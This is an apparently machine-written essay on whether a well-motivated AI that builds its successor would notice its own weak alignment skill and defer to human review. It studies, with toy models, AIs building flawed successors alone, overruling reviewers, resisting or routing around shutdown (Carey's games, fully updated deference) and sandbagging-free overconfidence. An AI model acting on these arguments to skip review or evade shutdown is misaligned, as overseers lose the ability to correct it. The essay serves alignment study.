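# Would a well-motivated AI recognize that it is bad at alignment and defer to others?

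## What does it mean for an AI to know the limits of its alignment skill?

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its designers or users intend. AI companies now use their existing systems to help design, train and test successors, which are usually more capable, and part of that work is making the successors aligned. Much of the worry about this practice is that an AI with bad goals could pass them on. But an AI with good goals could also fail because it is bad at alignment. A separate question is whether such an AI would notice that it lacks the skill and let someone else check or decide.

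Suppose a company asks an AI to train its successor, and the AI wants the successor to be safe. It writes the training data, runs the training, and then runs every test it can find or invent for deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. The successor passes them all, and the AI must decide whether to proceed. The successor may be safe, or it may have a fault that no test detects, perhaps because the fault appears only in longer tasks or with more power than any test allows, and the AI didn't think of it when designing the tests. The AI has the same good intentions and the same evidence in both cases.

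The AI discussed here is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming AI might approve a dangerous successor on purpose. Joe Carlsmith (2025) also sets scheming aside for much of the fifth essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, because he thinks alignment research by honest AIs can fail in ways worth understanding on their own terms. He calls one of these failures cluelessness, where people look at what the AI has produced and cannot tell what to think of it.

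### Motive, skill and judgement of one's own skill

The AI in this case has alignment motivation, meaning it wants its successors to be safe and to share the intended values. It may lack alignment competence, the skill to make a successor safe and to tell whether one has succeeded. It may also lack meta-competence, the ability to judge correctly how good one is at a task, here alignment. People can easily have some of these without the others. A junior engineer can care about a bridge, know that they can't work out its loads, and call a colleague for help. An engineer who cares as much and calculates as badly is dangerous if they trust their own results.

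The alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates motive from skill in his definition of alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. If the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned. Knowing more about H would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. Christiano includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one among the mistakes an aligned AI can make.

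He also says such an AI should decide when to ask by weighing how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its current guess, and how annoying the question would be. He adds that it can get this wrong too, and so fail to ask questions that it would have been better to ask. On this definition, then, an aligned AI can build its successor badly because it never asked for help that would have prevented the mistake.

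The result of that weighing depends heavily on how confident the AI is in its own alignment work. Suppose a flawed successor would do 100 units of damage, and a review that would catch the flaw has a downside of 5 units. An AI that puts the chance of a flaw at 2% expects only 2 units of damage without the review, so it skips it. If the true chance is 30%, the expected damage is 30 units. The AI had good motives and followed a sensible rule, but it decided badly because it overestimated its alignment skill.

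Christiano preferred his narrow definition partly because he thought many of the problems it leaves out were much less urgent. That seems right for most mistakes, since an assistant who buys the wrong fruit can go back to the shop. Building a successor is an exception, because a flawed successor has capabilities of its own and helps to build the next system.

### The basin of attraction

Christiano also makes an optimistic argument about what happens over many generations of AIs building AIs. It rests on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argues that agents in general prefer to build other agents that share their own preferences. An AI that has picked up a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would therefore tend to pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI, however, prefers to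 build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the rough version to get better, so it works to correct the distortion.

If that is right, designers don't have to hit the target exactly, because many nearby starting points lead to the same place. Christiano called this region a "basin of attraction", a term from mathematics. He contrasted two pictures of AIs designing AIs: walking along a balance beam, where they can fall off at any moment, and walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps correct themselves. Values may still drift as the systems grow more powerful, but unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility, the AI "will continue to attempt to correct and manage that drift". He called the argument simplified and "not at all formal".

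The word to notice is "attempt". Corrigibility settles which way the AI pushes, and how far it gets depends on skill. A toy model makes the condition explicit. Let *e* be the amount of misalignment that an AI starts from when it builds a successor. Suppose it finds and removes a fraction *c* of that amount, and through its own mistakes introduces a new amount *a*. The successor then has

*e′* = (1 − *c*)*e* + *a*,

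which is an improvement only if *ce* is greater than *a*. Start from 10 units. A line of AIs that each remove half and add 1 goes to 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, and levels off at 2. A line of AIs that each remove a tenth and add 2 goes to 11, then 11.9, then 12.7, and creeps up towards 20. If corrigibility gives out at 15, the seventh successor has left the basin, although every AI before it wanted its successor to be better.

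A commenter on Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) thought that a system which keeps searching its own reasoning for mistakes could eliminate them faster than it introduces new ones, provided it starts close enough and its builders are "appropriately careful". Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* gives three requirements. The AI must be willing to revise its own goals, the revisions must aim at what humans want, and repeated revisions must make net progress without leaving the basin. The first two depend on the AI's motives, but the third, Dearnaley writes, means succeeding at "a large and challenging STEM research project", which good motives don't guarantee. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has said that if AIs improve themselves with no human limit on the pace, occasional alignment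 failures could build on one another, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control.

Stopping is the one other way a line of unskilled AIs can stay in the basin. If the first AI in the failing series recognized that it would add more error than it removed, it could leave misalignment at 10 and tell the people in charge. This wouldn't repair anything, but they would still have a corrigible AI and time to find a better method. Meta-competence matters so much here because it substitutes for a skill the AI lacks. It is difficult because the AI has to estimate *a*, the errors it introduces without noticing, and it would presumably have fixed any it had noticed.

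Gillen criticizes the basin idea in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expecting testing to fix the detectable problems and then stall before it reaches the main ones. Others have built on the idea, including Ryan Greenblatt in "Basin of Good Deference", which is about humans handing over to AIs.

### From good motives to deference

Here, an AI defers to others when it lets them check or decide, by asking for review, waiting or declining. Good motives lead to deference only if four conditions hold.

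1. The AI cares whether its successor is safe.
2. It correctly estimates its own skill at making the successor safe.
3. It turns a low estimate into action.
4. It has someone competent to turn to.

The case of the well-motivated AI grants the caring. The other conditions are open, and none of them has to be very weak for the whole to be weak: if each held 80% of the time, independently of the rest, all three would hold together about half the time. (They may well not be independent. An AI that is poor at judging its own work could also be poor at choosing whom to ask.)

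An AI can judge its own work accurately and still not act on that judgment. For example, it might record a doubt about its tests in a log that nobody reads and then finish the job, because its training rewarded finishing jobs.

The AI can also act on its doubts in different ways. It can ask for review, handing its data, tests and doubts to someone else before the successor goes any further. It can slow down, by waiting for better tests or by building a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Or it can openly decline to build one, giving its reasons and leaving people free to overrule it or go on without it. Quietly doing the work badly instead would be sabotage. How much a review helps depends on how good the reviewer is, and slowing down helps if somebody uses the time. Declining depends on neither, though it helps less if others go ahead anyway. Another commenter on Dai's essay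 imagines a first-generation AI that weighs the odds of its own mistakes against human extinction and asks its makers to shut it down at once. Its makers agree with its reasoning but refuse, because within about ten years some less careful group would build an AI that made no such request.

The AI can do least about the condition concerning other people. Carlsmith points out that human researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. For the more conceptual parts of that research, there is often no better check than people thinking about it. Dai raises the further problem that the overseer's own values may be distorted. One of his examples is that many powerful people prefer advisers who reinforce what they already believe. Even if an AI does its part by deferring to such a person, the successor may be no safer.

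### Calibration and discrimination

A correct estimate is the easiest of the four conditions to measure, at least on ordinary tasks. Researchers ask a model how likely it is to succeed, let it try, and compare its estimates with the results to measure calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

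An AI that states 60% confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. Three imaginary AIs can illustrate how this affects deference. They attempt the same 100 tasks, and each succeeds on 45 of the 50 easier tasks and 15 of the 50 harder ones, so each fails 40 times. All three ask for review whenever their confidence is below 80%.

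| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Reviews requested | Failures sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | Yes | 0.50 | 100 | 40 of 40 |
| 90% on the easier half, 30% on the harder half | Yes | 0.81 | 50 | 35 of 40 |
| 99% on the easier half, 95% on the harder half | No | 0.81 | 0 | 0 of 40 |

The AI that always states 60% catches every failure, but only because it has people check everything. If the threshold were 50%, it would ask for no checks. The AI in the bottom row sorts its tasks as well as the one above it, but its numbers are all too high, so the sorting is useless under this rule. An AI deciding about one particular successor needs discrimination to tell that case from the ones it can handle, and calibration to tell when its doubt is large enough to act on.

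Both measures need outcomes that somebody can score. Code can be scored by running it, but there may be no agreed way to score whether a successor is aligned when the AI must decide. Good calibration on coding tasks is therefore indirect evidence of good calibration about alignment.

### How far AI systems already build their successors

By late 2026 AI systems do a substantial share of AI research, under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the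 successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work by the company's own measure, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

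AI systems are already very good at one kind of alignment research, reducing known failures in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Each agent took one failure, searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained the target model for about half an hour to try to raise its scores on several safety benchmarks. The best methods worked for all ten failures and carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to longer behavioural audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

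Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them. An agent whose fix does not work sees a low score, so it needs little insight into its own limits to know that it should try something else. They contrast these failures with hard-to-supervise tasks, where there are no clear criteria for success and human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is finding out what a model knows but does not report. An AI can get such a task wrong without a low score to reveal the mistake, and the people it might turn to can be wrong in the same way.

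## Why would good motives lead an AI to defer?

A doctor who wants a patient to live will show a puzzling scan to a colleague, because the colleague may notice something the doctor missed, a second look takes ten minutes, and a mistake could kill the patient. This doesn't require modesty or obedience. An AI that wants its successor to be safe has the same reason to ask for a review. It also has a reason to learn how often its own work goes wrong, so that it can judge when asking is worthwhile.

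This is the best argument that good motives lead to deference. Christiano's basin argument starts with an AI that already wants people to correct its errors, whereas this one is meant to show that an AI would want correction because it cares about the result. The argument can be stated precisely, so its assumptions are easy to see.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, but it doesn't know *U*, which may be negative. The robot can act without consulting the human, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, so both assign the outcome the same value.

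Suppose the human is rational, in the sense that she allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad. A robot that waits then gets *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The expected value of waiting is E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. A robot that decides alone can do no better than to act if *U* is positive on average and switch itself off if it isn't, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The advantage of waiting is therefore

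Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The advantage of waiting, Δ, is never negative, because waiting secures the better option in each possible case, while a robot deciding alone has to pick one option for all of them. Say that *U* is 10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%. Acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, so Δ is 4. If the robot is 99% sure that *U* is 10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so Δ is 0.1. At 100%, Δ is zero. It is also zero if the robot is sure that *U* is positive but has no idea how large it is, since the robot then thinks it knows what the human would say.

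Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a general theorem that free information never has negative value if it might change a decision. Here, the human's choice gives the robot information about the sign of *U*. If she presses the switch, the action must have been a bad idea, and the robot has avoided it. This works only because her choice depends on *U*. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and being off, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

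Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about what the human prefers and believes she is good at choosing what she prefers. But a designer can't ensure safety just by making the robot more uncertain. In the researchers' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

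The game is an imperfect model of building a successor. In the game, *U* is the action's value to the human, so she is the authority on it more or less by definition. Whether a successor has a hidden fault, however, is a question of fact, and the people in charge may know little more about it than the AI does. The argument still applies if they have some information or skill that the AI lacks, but its strength depends on how good they are at finding faults.

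### Deciding about a successor

Suppose that a good successor is worth 10, a bad one is worth −100, and building nothing is worth 0. A review costs 2. It stops 60% of bad successors and wrongly blocks 10% of good ones. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's successor is good. Then the AI's options are worth:

- building alone: 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100
- asking for review: 0.9 × 10*p* − 0.4 × 100(1 − *p*) − 2 = 49*p* − 42
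- declining: 0

The AI should decline to build if *p* is below about 0.86, ask for review if *p* is between 0.86 and about 0.95, and build alone above that. These thresholds are high because a bad successor does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. An AI that builds a good successor five times out of six shouldn't build even with a review, because this review lets too many bad successors through. A review that stopped 90% of bad successors would be the best option over a much wider range, from about 0.63 to 0.97.

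Now take an AI that believes *p* is 0.97 when it is really 0.7.

| Option | Expected value if *p* is 0.97, as the AI believes | Expected value if *p* is 0.7, as it really is |
|---|---|---|
| Build alone | 6.7 | −23 |
| Ask for review | 5.5 | −7.7 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The AI builds alone because it expects a gain of 6.7, but the true expected value is −23. With the same motives and the right value of *p*, it would have declined. Caring more about everything at stake wouldn't have helped, because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the thresholds.

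Giving failure more weight can make up for a moderate error in self-assessment, but not a large one. If the AI valued a bad successor at −1,000, it would decline to build alone whenever its estimated chance of success, *p*, was below about 0.98. An overconfident AI that put *p* at 0.97 would therefore decline, but one that put it at 0.999 would still build alone. The extra caution would also lead the AI to turn down a good deal of work that would have gone well.

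The example assumes that the AI picks the best option given its estimate. Language models seem to do this fairly well, so the main worry is whether the estimate is accurate.

### Would the AI check itself first?

An AI that wants its successor to be safe also wants to know whether it is good at making successors safe, but how much it wants to know depends on its current estimate, such as 0.97. So even a careful AI might rely on that estimate without testing it.

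A perfect test would reveal whether this successor is good before the AI builds it. An AI that believes the chance is 0.97 expects 6.7 from building without the test. With the test, it would build only if the successor were good and would expect 9.7, so it would give up at most 3 to run the test. But the true chance is 0.7, so the test would raise this AI's expected payoff from −23 to 7, a gain of 30. (An AI that knew the true chance would decline to build without the test, so it would gain 7 from the test, which matches the off-switch formula.) The AI undervalues the test by a factor of ten because it thinks failure is ten times rarer than it is. If running the test reduced the payoff by 5, the AI would skip it for reasons that would look responsible.

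The perfect test checks a single successor. An AI could also try to learn its general error rate, such as by using its methods on old cases where people know the answer. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that its method always works and a 10% chance that it works only 70% of the time, which gives an average success rate of 97%. A trial that showed which is true would let the AI build the successor if the method is sound and decline if it isn't. That would raise its expected payoff from 6.7 to 9, so the trial would be worth 2.3. If the AI thought there was only a 1% chance that the method was unreliable, the trial would be worth 0.23. But if the method does work only 70% of the time, the trial avoids an average loss of 23, whatever the AI thought beforehand.

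These numbers are somewhat reassuring, because even an overconfident AI should run a trial that takes little enough effort, as long as it has a little doubt. It can also reuse the result. An AI that expects to make twenty such decisions with the same method should value the trial at about 46, so it may consider a few days of work on old cases well worth the effort.

However, this is most reassuring when work is easy to check. Chen and colleagues' agents could find out whether a fix had worked by doing a short training run. On a hard-to-supervise task, nobody has a set of past cases with trustworthy answers, so even an AI that was eager to learn its error rate might have no way to measure it.

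### Fallible humans

The off-switch result assumes that the human chooses well, and people often don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because there is little doubt about what the car should do and a toddler couldn't help if something went wrong.

To cover cases between the toddler and the perfect judge, they let the human make mistakes, more often when less is at stake. They also assume that the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting becomes

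Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices follow *U* closely. The right-hand term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. When the right-hand term is larger, a robot that wants the best for her will not wait for her decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

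Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, take the objection further. In their model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The robot tries to work out what she really wants from her orders. They prove that if its model of her is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Unless she is perfectly rational, it does better, which requires it to disobey sometimes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains from its independence, but the gain takes longer to reach because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

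An AI with good motives and a poor overseer has a reason to overrule the overseer for the overseer's good. In the successor example, a reviewer who blocked half of the good successors and half of the bad ones would do no better than chance, and the AI would be right to always skip the review. AIs that understand their own training runs better than their reviewers do may be in roughly this position, or believe they are.

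Acting on that belief is risky because the theorem covers only a robot with a correct model. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with incorrect models. A robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the model instead included extra things the human didn't care about, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. An AI whose model leaves things out is therefore the one that most needs a human reviewer, and also the most likely to discount what the reviewer says. For example, if a reviewer holds up work on a successor because of a kind of fault the AI has never thought of, the objection will make no sense to the AI and will look like one more human mistake.

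Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to notice this. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation), and for each one it works out what it would have done if it had heard only that order. Their robot assumes whatever preferences best explain what it has heard, so it should agree with almost any first order, because some preferences would usually make that order a good one. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. With this check, the robot did better when its model was incomplete and no worse when the model was complete.

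The robot shows a very simple form of meta-competence by treating its disagreements with people as evidence about itself. This would transfer only partly to a capable AI, which might attribute a disagreement to the reviewer's ignorance and sometimes be right. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, and that designers make sure they err on the side of obedience until then. An AI that hasn't yet built a successor whose safety people could confirm surely hasn't reached that point.

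### An AI that is wrong and certain

An AI can be uncertain about a great deal and still have no reason to defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, demonstrates this with some small games. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind the off-switch game, in which an AI tries to maximize a human's reward while learning what that reward is.)

In the basic game, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and she advises the AI. In 90% of cases the AI has the right reward function. In the other 10%, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so this AI takes the risky action no matter what she advises. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, it does 50 units of damage. This lowers the average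 value of the game by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases add.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. The AI with the sign error is very uncertain about how much it will gain, which could be 2 or 54, but it is sure that the result will be positive, so its Δ is zero. An order to shut down gives it no reason to think that the action is bad, because it has already ruled that out.

The average value rises to 0.9 if the AI has a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders, because the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. This gain disappears if the AI can find a route around the point where the switch works, since the faulty AI will take it. Carey then tries rewarding the AI for shutting down. If the reward is large, the AI shuts down even when it is working properly, and nobody benefits. If the reward exactly matches what the AI expected to earn by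 carrying on, the AI will avoid the switch for even a small gain and let people use it if avoiding it would bring even a small loss.

Carey notes that a mistaken prior (the probabilities an AI starts with before it sees any evidence) causes the same trouble as a sign error in the reward function. A sign error looks like a fault in the AI's motives, but an AI with good motives can still have a mistaken prior. However much it wants a safe successor, it won't ask about a kind of fault to which it gives zero probability.

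A defender of the off-switch argument can answer that the AI doesn't need an accurate picture of its own failings, only some doubt that it is right, which a well-designed AI would always have. This works when waiting loses nothing and the human is a perfect judge. When asking sacrifices some value, the AI's doubt must be large enough to justify the loss. In the successor example, even if the review caught every bad successor and passed every good one, the AI would give up 2 for it only if it put the chance of failure above 2%.

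Carey doubts that designers can guarantee that an AI will be uncertain enough to defer. An AI can't feasibly reason about all possible worlds and values, so its builders will use approximations. If it then allows for only some kinds of error, it will resist correction of the others. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small, verified part of the system than on everything the system believes being correct.

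### When the AI has learned all it can

An AI that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it is no longer uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

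The robot in the off-switch game can act, wait or switch itself off. Yudkowsky's side points out that a more capable AI could also refuse to let people switch it off, study them until it has learned everything useful, and then act. The AI would prefer this to handing over the decision, because it gets the humans' information and keeps its own abilities. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now. The article's example is an AI that wants to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is sincerely uncertain about the colour, so it asks, but once it hears "red", it has no more use for people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned a version of the problem. In their model, the human's decision is the robot's *only* source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it wants to know, and then decide.

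Russell replied that refusing shutdown in order to keep observing is also an action, and one that could do harm, for instance by using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line. The AI should therefore ask about that too, unless it is certain that people would permit it. He thought the paperclip example worked only because somebody had given the AI a prior that excluded what people really want. Yudkowsky answered that the AI needn't become certain, because it stops looking once further evidence isn't worth gathering. He expected that under any learning rule anyone can currently write down, its best guess at that point would be disastrously far from human values. According to the article, Yudkowsky is right if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing can correct, and otherwise Russell is right.

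An AI that infers a person's goal by watching what they do can stop learning before it is certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes a proof that if the action the AI sees is the best one under both the true goal and some other goal, its confidence in the true goal stays below 100%, however reliably the person acts. The remaining doubt may not make the AI defer, because it gains nothing by waiting for the person's next decision if it expects that decision to fit both goals too.

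If the AI has good motives, this objection is perhaps not very worrying as far as values go, because an AI that had really learned what people want, and so no longer needed to ask, would be a success. The objection is more serious for skill, because an AI can run out of tests just as it can run out of questions.

Suppose the AI starts out thinking that its successor has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of having a fault that its tests can catch. Each test has a 50% chance of catching such a fault if earlier tests missed it. The AI doesn't consider faults that its tests can't catch, but there is actually a 24% chance of one. The successor keeps passing tests, and the payoffs are the same as before.

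| Tests passed | AI's estimate that the successor is good | What it would do if it had to decide now | True chance that the successor is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Decline | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.89 | Ask for review | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.94 | Ask for review | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.97 | Build alone | 0.70 |

After one or two tests, the AI is willing to ask for help. After three, it sees no need, although its real chance of success has barely changed and would stay below 0.72 however many more tests it ran. It should have declined all along. If the tests take little effort, it won't ask for a review in the middle rows either, because it can run the next test instead and save the 2 units. A conscientious engineer would take each of these steps, but this diligence removes the AI's reason to ask for help.

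### Corrigibility as the only aim

Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, wants designers to stop relying on the AI's uncertainty to make it defer. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility the AI's only aim, rather than one aim among several or a by-product of wanting good results. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) describe such an AI. Its overriding goal is to empower a particular person or group, its principal, to understand, correct and control it. It tells the principal about its uncertainties and possible flaws without being asked, and it accepts shutdown. When it faces an irreversible or ambiguous decision, it asks for guidance, which Potham and Harms call "beeping for advice", so that irreparable mistakes don't accumulate.

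Their small examples show the reasoning more clearly than the definition. In one, an AI finds the refrigerator door open. It closes the door and tells the principal, because the principal can reopen the door but nobody can save spoiled food. In another, an AI told to maximize a company's profits first asks over what period, by what methods, and whether it should point out harm to others.

This proposal is attractive for the successor problem because the AI's opinion of its own skill matters much less. The AI whose estimate is 0.97 would build alone if it weighed costs and benefits, but under this proposal it would ask anyway, because releasing a successor is hard to undo. People can also list many irreversible steps in advance, which is easier than getting an AI to estimate the errors it can't see.

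The AI still has to judge whether a step is irreversible, and it could be wrong about that too, for example if it thinks of a training run as a harmless experiment that it can delete afterwards. Asking the principal also makes the decision subject to the principal's limitations. If the principal hears the AI's doubts and says to go ahead, the AI goes ahead. In one of the examples Potham and Harms wrote to teach models corrigibility, an AI that refuses a hateful writing task counts as *failing*, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. An AI like this could warn people about a dangerous successor, but it couldn't keep resisting if they insisted on going ahead. Harms calls corrigible AI extremely vulnerable to misuse and says that it must answer only to wise people.

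Gillen raises a different problem in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. MIRI originally described a corrigible AI as one that understands it may be flawed. Gillen argues that the AI in Harms's proposal lacks this understanding and holds back from changing itself only because its principal wants it to. When the AI and its principal work together on the next version of the AI, it has a strong incentive to let the principal make certain mistakes, or even to encourage them. To prevent this, the proposal depends on a separate aversion to manipulating the principal.

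Harms has since withdrawn part of the case. A note added to *0. CAST* says that the attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically". Harms also doubts that an AI that is *almost* corrigible would become more so over time, and sees reasons to suspect the opposite. Evidence from real systems could help settle that, but when Rob Wiblin interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in October 2025, no benchmarks or training runs had tested the idea.

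## Why might a well-motivated AI fail to see that it is incompetent?

Wei Dai distinguishes two ways that handing alignment research to AIs can go wrong. An AI may not try very hard, because it cares more about appearing to succeed. Or it may try hard and still make innocent mistakes, because it isn't good at difficult alignment problems. Dai thinks the innocent mistakes could be the more serious danger, since a lack of effort also shows up on easy tasks, where ordinary users notice it. If developers fixed the lack of effort, they might end up with AIs that seem aligned but produce solutions that only look good, both to people and to the AIs themselves.

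A well-motivated AI that recognized its solutions were bad would have good reason to ask for help or stop. But it may be unable to recognize this because it lacks the skill to judge its work, because it gets no feedback when it fails, because the faults will appear only under conditions that don't exist yet, or because its training has discouraged it from doubting itself.

### Judging the work may take the skill that is missing

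People who don't know the rules of grammar write ungrammatical sentences and, for the same reason, don't notice them on rereading. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed that many skills work like this, so that unskilled people do badly and also lack the knowledge they would need to realize it.

Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell undergraduates on logic, grammar, and how well they could tell which jokes professional comedians find funny. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but estimated that they were at the 62nd.

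A few weeks after the grammar test, the best and worst students came back to mark five other students' tests. The worst students' marks correlated less closely with the true scores, at 0.37 on average against 0.66 for the best students. Seeing better work than their own didn't make the worst students rate themselves lower. In another study, 140 students tried ten logic puzzles, and half of them then had a ten-minute lesson in solving such puzzles. Students in the bottom quarter had solved 0.3 puzzles on average. Those who had the lesson lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

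The students who were given the lesson realized how badly they had done because they had learned how to do the task properly. If alignment is like this, an AI would need to become competent at alignment before it could discover that it had been incompetent.

Critics argue that the Dunning–Kruger pattern is mostly statistical. Some of the lowest-scoring students had bad luck on the day, which lowered their scores but not their opinion of themselves, so they seem to overestimate themselves. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) point out in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that people near the bottom of the scale have little room to guess too low and people near the top have little room to guess too high. People also tend to think they are better than average, and if everyone guesses around the 60th percentile, the worst performers will be the furthest off. The errors look milder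 in raw scores. Scientific American noted that in one of the logic studies, the bottom quarter got about 10 of 20 questions right, the top quarter got 17, and both guessed about 14.

*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) removed the problem of luck by measuring skill on one set of puzzles and self-assessment on another. In the study, 151 current and former students answered 90 puzzles with two possible answers each, and rated their confidence after each one from 1 to 4. As usual, the weakest students overestimated their overall performance the most. Weak students were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. But they were less confident than strong students. The weakest gave an average rating of about 2.3, roughly what the strongest gave their wrong answers. Differences in performance alone explained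 the pattern of overestimation, and poor insight did not help explain it further. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the dual-burden account is false.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, found more support for the idea that people who do badly on a test are also worse at judging their own answers. They repeated the grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people each and compared two models of how people estimate their scores. In both, a person starts with a belief about their ability and adjusts it according to which answers they think they got right. The starting belief pulls low estimates up, so low scorers would overestimate themselves somewhat even if everyone judged their answers equally well. However, the model in which low scorers are also worse judges fitted the data better. In the best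 model for logic, someone who gets every question wrong judges their answers no better than chance, while someone with a perfect score misjudges 35% of them.

The two studies differ on what causes the overestimation, but both found that people who are bad at a task are worse at telling their successes from their failures. McIntosh and colleagues give a reason that isn't specific to humans: someone who lacks the information to find the right answers also lacks the information to know which of their answers are right. An AI that is bad at alignment should therefore be unable to tell which of its successors are faulty. The human evidence gives much less reason to think that a lack of skill would make the AI overconfident on average.

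Kruger and Dunning also expected exceptions where judging a performance takes different abilities from producing it. A basketball coach, for example, can recognize a good dunk and know that he can't do one. Some alignment work is like this. Chen and colleagues' agents could see from the benchmark that a fix had failed, even if they didn't understand why. But to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing, an AI probably needs the same understanding it would need to build a good one.

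Another exception gives an AI less protection. Kruger and Dunning thought that people overrate themselves only in fields where they know enough to produce an answer that seems right. Hardly anyone believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs without knowing Slovenian. Language models can write a plausible plan for almost any problem, so they will seldom find themselves unable to start.

### Little safe feedback

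Kruger and Dunning wondered why their students hadn't learned about their weaknesses from years of schoolwork. They answered, in part, that on some tasks people never find out about their mistakes, and that people can blame a failure on something other than a lack of skill.

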